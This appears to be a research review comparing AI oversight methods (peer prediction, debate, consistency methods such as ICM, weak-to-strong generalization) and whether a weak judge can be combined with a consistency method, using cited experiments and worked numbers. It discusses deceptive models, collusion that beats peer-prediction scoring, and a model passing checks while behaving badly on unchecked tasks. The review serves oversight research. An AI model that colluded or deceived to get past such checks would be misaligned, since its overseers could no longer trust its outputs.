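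The idea is that a student who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a student who got it wrong can't work backwards to the right answer. The score resembles ICM's mutual predictability, but it compares different models' answers to the same question rather than one model's labels for different questions.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, "yes" and "no", and each model independently gets it right 80% of the time. Two honest models agree 68% of the time. After reading Alice's "yes", the expert raises its probability that Bob also said "yes" from 50% to 68%.

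| What the models do | Alice's average score |
|---|---|
| All answer honestly | +0.07 |
| Alice guesses and the others are honest | −0.07 |
| Alice reverses her answers and the others are honest | −0.21 |
| All say "yes" to everything, and the expert expects this | 0 |
| All reverse their answers, and the expert expects this | +0.07 |

Alice loses points if she alone stops being honest, so honesty is an equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues prove this in general, and also that no other equilibrium scores higher on average. But the last two rows are equilibria too, and the last one scores exactly as high as honesty because reversed answers carry the same information. CCS has the same problem when it doesn't identify which of its two piles is "true". The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that training produces honesty, although models that start out mostly honest are probably more likely to stay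 that way.

The proof also assumes a shared prior, meaning all the models agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Models with different training data won't agree exactly. A second theorem allows some disagreement if there are enough participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, one model's answer never changes the probability of another's by more than a factor of 2.7, and no two models' probabilities for the same answer differ by more than that factor. To guarantee with 95% probability that lying gains a model at most 0.1 points on average, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

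### A tiny expert against a lone judge

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert with 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on a single judge's ratings worked less well, even though the larger of the two judges they tried had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert.

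Three of the four copies were honest, so most of the answers the expert had to predict were honest. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that nobody had trained to deceive. Peer prediction seems able to restore a model's lost truthfulness, but these results give no sign that it can make an ordinary model more truthful.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones by the same model. Lone judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it tended to improve as the size gap grew. The researchers explain that Alice's answer adds little for a capable expert, which can predict Bob's answer by solving the problem itself. A weak expert has to rely on Alice's answer, so her honesty matters more.

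This pattern has exceptions. With Qwen participants of 7 billion parameters, an expert with 0.36 billion gave the honest copy the higher score on 79% of questions, but one with 3 billion did so on only 44%. A weak expert isn't always better, though, since an expert with 7 billion parameters reached 81% with participants of 1.5 billion.

Another of their tests comes closest to directly comparing the two approaches, because it includes a separate consistency-based score alongside peer prediction and a lone judge. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with whether an answer was correct. The participating models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

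| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Lone judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The smallest judges were close to useless, and peer prediction beat them. But the best judge did better than the best peer prediction score, and from 1 billion parameters upwards the judge beat both alternatives. The scores' correlations with accuracy are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong, while the scores vary by degree. When the researchers averaged the results by subject, peer prediction scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in maths but at about zero in the humanities.

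Peer prediction is also vulnerable to collusion. In a group of four participants with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or more deceivers scored better than them. With a smaller expert, the honest models lost their clear advantage only when three of the four participants were deceptive.

The main limitation for comparing the two approaches is that the consistency method was compared with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10, with no opponent to point out flaws. The judge's failure doesn't show that debate would fail too, though debate might not help judges this small. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a judge with 4 billion parameters gained nothing from a critic, although that critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting errors.

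*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports a similar test on harder maths. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems, and wrong solutions designed to convince. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution alone. But the honest solutions had higher coherence scores, which measure how much more probable the solutions are together than separately. The "judge" in this test was an especially weak comparison, because it only measured how probable the text was and wasn't asked whether the solutions were correct.

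The same paper describes debate as an exact case of coherence optimisation. Its proof covers two models that keep revising their arguments in response to each other, without a judge or a verdict, so it doesn't show that debate before a judge is a consistency method.

### Discussion against a simple vote

In multi-agent discussion, the models settle the answer by agreement, without a judge. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much exchanging arguments contributes. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including the school maths problems of GSM8K. The copies either voted immediately or first discussed their answers for two, three or five rounds.

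| Model and test | One copy | Immediate vote | Best discussion format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.1% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 73.9% | 87.3% | 81.3% |

On average, voting did better than even the best discussion format, which the researchers could identify only because they had the correct answers. Discussion did better on a few benchmarks, such as medical questions answered by Qwen, but extra rounds of discussion usually lowered accuracy.

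Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of discussion. Suppose five copies each start with 6 points of belief in the right answer and 4 in a wrong one, so each answers correctly 60% of the time. After each round, a copy adds one point to an answer for every copy that gave it, including itself. On average, three copies give the right answer and two give the wrong one, so after one round the points are 9 to 6, which is still 60%. A particular discussion may go better or worse, but the expected belief in the right answer never changes, so the process is what statisticians call a martingale. A majority vote before any discussion would be right 68% of the time.

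In the model, each copy counts the others' answers and ignores their reasons. That may describe many discussions fairly well, but debate is useful because one reason the judge can check may outweigh any number of votes, and the model leaves this out.

### When every copy agrees and is wrong

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compares three methods on the same questions: a single answer, the majority of three answers, and a debate in which two copies of the model criticise each other before a moderator gives a verdict. Each method had a limit of 960 tokens per question. The questions came from GSM8K and from MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts.

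| Test and model | Single answer | Vote of three | Exchange with moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

No method did best in every test. Token use also differed despite the shared limit. On MuSiQue, Llama typically wrote 518 tokens in an exchange and 26 for a vote. Ministral's poor voting result on GSM8K probably comes from sampling settings that produced broken arithmetic.

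In the study, Llama's three votes agreed on 127 MuSiQue questions, but the shared answer was right only 52% of the time. The exchange corrected 17 of the wrong answers but made 18 of the right ones wrong. It helped much more on the 74 questions where all three votes differed, correcting 16 answers and making 2 wrong. A supervisor could therefore use disagreement to decide when an exchange is fairly safe, but would miss many of the errors an exchange could fix.

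The abstract overstates this last point. It reports that the votes were unanimous but wrong in 66% of the cases where the exchange helped, but that figure includes votes that split two to one. The correct figure is 17 out of 47, or 36%.

Hu and colleagues also tried a simple way to find the unanimous errors. They asked Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong, then asked whether it wanted to change the answer. Llama proposed a new answer in all 127 cases, including the 66 where its first answer was right, so its response didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The prompt's wording may have caused this.

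### Agreement on the answer but not the reasons

Models that agree after a discussion may not have accepted one another's reasoning. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of three models that all correctly recommend atropine for a patient with a slow heartbeat, but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works.

One experiment had three copies of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model discuss about 1,000 medical questions, then compared the reasoning of the copies that chose the same answer. On the harder of two question sets, the share of reasoning steps that contradicted another copy's reasoning fell from 14.4% to 5.4% after discussion. But the reasoning also became slightly less similar, and accuracy didn't change. The copies seem to have removed contradictory steps without replacing them with shared ones.

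The fall in contradictions is less certain than it looks, because the measure excludes questions on which no two copies agree. These questions made up 14.2% of the harder set after discussion. If they all counted as entirely contradictory, the contradiction rate would be higher after discussion than for copies that had no discussion. The loss of similarity remains after a comparable check, but it was close to zero on the easier set.

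Wang and Yang then required each copy to support its claims with a named medical fact and say whether it agreed with the others' claims. The copies' reasoning became much more similar, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points on both sets, a drop that could be due to chance. Even so, the result suggests that a method can make reasoning more consistent without improving the answers.

### Training on the outcome of a discussion

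Discussion looks more useful as a source of training data. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model exchange answers and take a majority vote. They then trained the model to prefer reasoning that led to the majority answer over reasoning that didn't.

One experiment compared training on a discussion with two ways of training on an immediate vote, using four models and two sets of maths problems. Training on the discussion produced the larger gain in six of the eight combinations of model and problem set. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, training on the discussion raised accuracy by 18.2 points. Training on an immediate vote raised it by 12.9 points under the same type of training and lowered it by 13.5 points under the other type.

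The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality, because the discussion version also showed the model its peers' arguments during training. Some of the gains may come from learning to finish an answer within the 256-token limit, although Samanta and colleagues found that improvements persisted without the limit. They also set the labels before each round of training, which should make the collapses seen in other majority-vote experiments less likely.

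These studies are only partly relevant to debate before a judge. A model in a discussion can abandon a right answer before the vote, whereas a debater who has to defend that answer keeps it in front of the judge. Most of the studies also have no judge, and Hu and colleagues' moderator is no weaker than the models it moderates. The studies show that exchanging arguments often adds little when equally capable models then vote, but a weaker judge has more to learn from the exchange.

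### Why the published numbers can't settle it

One could also compare the approaches using published results on GSM8K. The most relevant debate experiment, in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), used 100 problems, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The benchmark measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than for a false answer. If the judge gives the true answer with probability *p* after a system argues for it, and the false answer with probability *q* after a system argues for that, the reported score simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*), with a maximum of 2. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer this score to judge accuracy because a judge who believed everything would look accurate with today's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose to argue for the correct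 answer more than 90% of the time, but such a judge would give it no incentive to keep doing so.

Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. Expressed as probabilities, the judge gave the true answer an average of about 81% alone and 85% after a debate in which both sides wrote at the same time. The benchmark didn't include a consistency method.

| Study | Task on GSM8K | Models | Baseline | Result |
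|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Mark a solution right or wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuning on correct labels | 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% |
| Canavan and colleagues | Choose between two solutions, one with a distracting feature | Llama 3.1 base models with prompts or probes | The same methods without the distraction | Most lost over 10 points when a professor appeared to agree with one solution |
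| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Give probabilities to two answers after hearing arguments | GPT-4o-mini as judge; Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models as debaters | The judge alone | Score of 1.37–1.42, against 1.24 |
| Choi and colleagues | Solve the problem | Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B | One copy | 87.3% accuracy, against 73.9% |

Debate's 85% and ICM's 77% don't show that debate works better, because the first is an average probability, the second is the share of correct marks, and the tasks aren't equally hard. Suppose a method gives each solution a score, and the scores for right and wrong solutions follow normal curves of equal width. If it marks single solutions with 77% accuracy, it would be right about 85% of the time when choosing between a right solution and a wrong one, so the same ability would produce both figures.

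The different baselines also make the comparison harder. ICM's result shows how close a model can get to one trained on correct labels, while the benchmark shows how much debate helps a judge who already does well alone. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to give both the same solutions and underlying models. They could then measure how often each method rewards a true answer more than a false one, which doesn't require the two kinds of reward to share a scale.

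## Does adding a weak judge to a consistency method beat either alone?

In theory, the combination beats either alone, provided that the judge and the consistency method make different mistakes. A consistency method can reduce a vast number of possible labellings to a few, from which even a weak judge can usually choose well. But if the judge shares the belief behind one of the wrong labellings, collecting more verdicts only adds support for that labelling. The closest experiments test parts of this idea. Some combine a weak labeller with a stronger model's own answers or debates, and one adds a few correct answers to ICM.

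### What a poor judge can add

Suppose a method like CCS has narrowed the marks for the 1,000 maths solutions to two opposite labellings, one of them entirely correct. A judge who is right 65% of the time, with independent errors, then marks 15 of the solutions, and the supervisor keeps the labelling that matches most of those verdicts. This selects the correct labelling about 89% of the time, so on average 887 of the marks will be right, compared with 650 if the judge marks every solution and 500 if a coin toss decides the labelling.

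That average includes an 11% chance that every mark is wrong, which falls to about 1% with 51 verdicts. Real methods also make mistakes, and if the better labelling is only 90% accurate, 15 verdicts are enough to identify it 83% of the time.

Information theory shows how much work the consistency method saves. A verdict that is right with probability *p* carries at most

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

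bits of information, where one bit decides between two equally likely options. For a judge who is right 65% of the time, this is 0.066 bits. The rule about conflicting answers leaves 5²⁵⁰ ways to mark the solutions. If they were all equally likely, choosing among them would take about 580 bits, or at least 8,800 verdicts. If a method could narrow them down to 1,024, the choice would take ten bits, or at least 150 verdicts.

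### When the judge shares the mistake

Now suppose the two remaining labellings are the true one and the one that matches what people believe. They agree on 900 solutions and differ on 100 that contain a popular mistake, so only verdicts on those 100 can help the supervisor choose between them. Say the judge is right on 70% of the 900 but only 20% of the 100, because it tends to make the popular mistake too. Its overall accuracy is still 65%. The table shows how often the supervisor picks the true labelling after taking verdicts on solutions where the two differ.

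| Remaining labellings | Judge's overall accuracy | Accuracy where they differ | 1 verdict | 3 verdicts | 15 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth and its reverse | 65% | 65% | 65% | 72% | 89% |
| The truth and popular belief | 65% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |

In the second row, each extra verdict makes the wrong choice more certain. The result could still look like a success, because the popular labelling is right about 900 solutions and the judge alone would be right about only 650. But the popular labelling is wrong about the 100 solutions where the supervisor most needed help.

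The combination therefore works only if the judge is right more than half the time on the items where the remaining labellings differ, however accurate it is elsewhere. Its verdicts must also be fairly independent. If the judge applies one theory to a whole topic, and that theory has a 65% chance of being right, 15 verdicts based on it are no better than one.

A supervisor might look for shared mistakes by checking how often the judge and the method agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that does this:

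$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*_obs is the share of items that the judge and the labelling both get right or both get wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors are unrelated. For a judge who is right 65% of the time and a labelling that is 90% accurate, *c*_exp is 62%. If the judge is also wrong on every mislabelled item, *c*_obs is 75% and *k* is 0.34. Higher agreement is a bad sign in this case, but the supervisor can recognise this only by knowing both accuracies, which requires knowing the correct answers to some items.

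Goel and colleagues refine the measure to account for models' confidence and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar. This fits the condition, although the tasks may also have differed in other ways.

Goel and colleagues' other findings are less encouraging. All nine AI judges they tested gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a capable AI judge may share more of the errors it is supposed to catch.

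Debate can also introduce shared errors, because the judge may adopt the critic's mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But the judge and critic always came from the same model family, which may have made it harder for the judge to notice the critic's errors.

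### Mixing weak labels with the model's own answers

An early OpenAI experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), combined weak supervision with a strong model's existing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. The student usually became more accurate than the small model. They measured this improvement as a share of the accuracy gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct answers.

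Plain fine-tuning pushes the student to copy its supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, the researchers added a confidence loss, which also rewards the student for sticking to its own answers:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x),f_w(x)\right)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x),\hat f(x)\right)$$

In this formula, *f*(*x*) is the student's probability that an answer is right, *f_w*(*x*) is the supervisor's, and *f̂*(*x*) is *f*(*x*) rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a probability that differs from its target. The weight *α* rises to 0.75 for the largest students.

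The loss amounts to training the student on a weighted average of its own prediction and the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance of being right and the student predicts it is wrong. With a weight *α* of 0.75 on the student's prediction, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so the student mostly keeps its own prediction. If the student predicts the answer is right, the target is 92.5%.

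The confidence loss raised the median share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80% on 22 language datasets when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The loss also uses some information about the answers, because the researchers set the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch counted as right, which suited their balanced data.

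This is good evidence that weak labels plus the model's own confident answers can beat weak labels alone. It is weaker evidence about consistency, because the loss doesn't check whether different answers are consistent with each other. The researchers also tried a term that rewarded the student for answering a question and its rephrased version the same way, but it didn't improve results on the datasets they selected.

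*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also tests what happens when the student can easily copy the supervisor's errors. In one experiment, the errors came from flipping correct labels at random. The student couldn't predict them, so they largely cancelled out and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels were just as accurate but came from a classifier that used some of the student's own internal features, the student copied the errors and barely improved.

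A more extreme version added a sentence to each question stating the weak model's opinion. The student then closed only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it closed 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks, so relying on the student's own confidence helped little when the weak model's opinion was easy to read off.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. The researchers warn that this may be misleading, because their models were not specifically trained to predict what small models would say. Future models, by contrast, will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. Shi, Cheng and colleagues also find, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, that strong models overfit to weak supervisors' wrong labels.

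### Adding debate to the weak labels

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to improve the weak labels themselves. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argue for opposite answers over three turns. A 7-billion-parameter model reads the question and the debate, and is trained on correct answers to pick the right side. It then labels new examples for training the larger model. The final version averages the labels of four small models that read different debates.

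| What was tested | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Student trained on its labels | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| The same with a confidence loss | 91.4% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 49.5% |
| Student, labels from one weak model with debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Student, labels from four weak models with different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
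| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

The full method closed 57–77% of the gap between the weak model and the student trained on correct labels, but that gap was only two to four points. The method beat ordinary weak labels by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The result on AnthropicHH, where the task is to predict which of two responses people prefer, means very little because even the student trained on correct labels did about as well as guessing.

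Most of the gain came from using several debates. A single debate added at most 0.2 points, and four small models that all read the same debate did barely better than one. This supports the view that supervisors need to make different mistakes. It is weaker evidence on whether debate is better than consultancy, because students trained on consultancy labels were only 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than those trained on labels from a single debate.

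The study compares debate with the confidence loss but doesn't combine them. The confidence loss didn't help here on average, possibly because the student was only twice the size of the supervisor. An earlier paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), describes a more direct design in which the weak model reads the final arguments of a debate and gives a verdict, which is then used as a label for the student.

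### Adding four correct answers to ICM

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, come closer to combining a consistency method with a judge. They used ICM to work out how people in different countries would answer survey questions, then gave the model those answers as examples in its prompt. For the three countries where this worked worst, they added some human input:

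1. Run ICM on the survey questions for one country.
2. Find the label that the other labels predict least well.
3. Replace it with the majority answer from the real survey, and don't let ICM change it.
4. Run ICM again to choose the remaining labels.

They did this once in each of four splits of the data, so each country received four correct labels. The table shows accuracy on new questions for each way of choosing which questions to label.

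| Country | Least predictable label | Active learning | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

The paper reports a gain of more than thirty points for Nigeria, but its figures are hard to reconcile. It describes the starting accuracy as roughly even, and a thirty-point rise from 50% would end well above 70%. If the 33% in the results is a relative gain, accuracy rose from about 53% to 70%, or 17 points.

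Chance alone would also probably have produced some improvement, because the researchers chose these countries for their low scores. The other countries showed no significant change. Still, ICM's coherence score fell for all three countries as accuracy rose, so the labelling with the higher coherence score was not the most accurate one.

The experiment doesn't test a weak judge, because every added label was correct. If a judge were right 65% of the time, about a third of its labels would be wrong, and ICM would adjust the other labels to fit them. The target also makes the problem easier, because a method that finds what most people believe gets the right answer here but would fail if the supervisor wanted the truth.

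Mahbub and colleagues offer a reason to keep the consistency method even if a judge can supply equally accurate labels. They randomly altered ICM's labels to make a set that was less coherent but just as accurate. Accuracy on both survey benchmarks was about eight points higher with ICM's original labels. But a real judge's mistakes often follow a pattern, so they might damage coherence less than random changes do, and might be harder for the method to correct.

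### Two proposals from 2023 and the objections to them

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (Leike, 2023) lists several ways to join the two approaches. In one, people judge a set of debates, and developers train their strongest model to extend those verdicts to new debates. In another, developers train a model with scalable oversight and use weak-to-strong methods only to check the result.

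Leike also suggests applying many consistency checks at once, including logical rules, cross-examination and comparisons with what researchers can see inside the model. A model that passed all of them would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new check should make consistent lying harder, so with enough checks a model might be unable to do it.

The human simulator is a problem for this argument because it might pass more checks with little extra ability. Leike separately objects to relying on weak-to-strong methods because developers must eventually trust the model on tasks they can't check. A superhuman model would probably recognise those tasks, and could behave well on all the others.

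Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, propose two more specific combinations:

- **Use confident verdicts.** A person compares two answers after reading the model's own critiques of them, and records how sure they are. Developers then train only on the confident verdicts, or on all of them with a loss that encourages confidence.
- **Add noise to assisted answers.** A person breaks a task into parts and gives them to copies of a weaker model. A stronger model learns from the combined answers, with some random errors added so that it doesn't simply learn to imitate the person and the assistants.

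Simple versions of both ideas had already given poor results in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70–80%. Adding random errors made the student worse at imitating its supervisor without making it more accurate. These were preliminary tests with little tuning, and they didn't include critiques or human assistance.

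Radhakrishnan and colleagues want researchers to compare combined methods with each method alone, and to test them against models that try to defeat them. A commenter on their post doubts that any weak-to-strong method could pass the adversarial test, though some forms of scalable oversight might. If the commenter is right, a combination could be less secure than debate alone whenever the weak-to-strong component determines the answer.

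### Where in the process should the judge come in?

The judge can choose among consistent labellings, give verdicts that a consistency check then filters, or rule on contradictions that debaters point out. The table lists the tests most relevant to each design.

| Design | How shared mistakes get through | Related tests |
|---|---|---|
| The judge chooses among consistent labellings | The judge holds the belief behind a wrong labelling | Mahbub and colleagues, with correct survey answers in place of a judge |
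| A consistency check filters the judge's verdicts | The judge makes the same mistake every time | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, filtering by confidence instead of consistency |
| Debaters show the judge contradictions | The false answers are consistent, or the judge rejects the wrong one | Cohen and colleagues' cross-examination, in which the examiner also gives the verdict |

Choosing among labellings needs the fewest verdicts, but the supervisor has to pick the questions well. Another commenter on Radhakrishnan and colleagues' post suggests that the strong model could look for test cases that separate its hypotheses about what the supervisor wants and are easy for the supervisor to label. This would work well if the competing labelling tracked a feature such as neat presentation, because a solution can be neat and obviously wrong. It is much harder if the competing labelling tracks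 popular belief, because the cases that separate popular belief from the truth are, by definition, ones that people get wrong. Mixing in labels from easy tasks has the same limitation.

Filtering a weak judge's verdicts for consistency removes some guesses but keeps the mistakes the judge makes every time. Suppose a supervisor runs each debate twice, swapping the order of the arguments, and keeps a verdict only if the judge gives it both times. If the judge is right 65% of the time and its errors in the two runs are independent, 54.5% of the verdicts survive and 77.5% of those are right. If the judge is instead always right on half the questions, always wrong on 20%, and guesses at random on the rest, its overall accuracy is still 65%, but 85% of verdicts survive and only 68% of those are right. The filter is also likely to discard hard questions, which may be the ones where the supervisor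 most needs an answer.

Showing contradictions to the judge is the most promising of these designs because it can change the judge's verdict. In Wang's experiment on judge hacking, a strong judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. If another solution to the same problem gave 41, a program could flag the conflict and a critic could point to the sum, which almost any judge could check. Cross-examination already does some of this, but a consistency method could search all 1,000 solutions for conflicts before the debate begins.

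A supervisor could also combine these designs by holding debates only on the questions where the remaining labellings differ. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, many of the judges began with false beliefs, and debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. If 15 such judges made independent errors, their majority would pick the right labelling 24% of the time before the debate and 73% after it. The 73% figure is uncertain because the judges' accuracy after the debate wasn't clearly above 50%.
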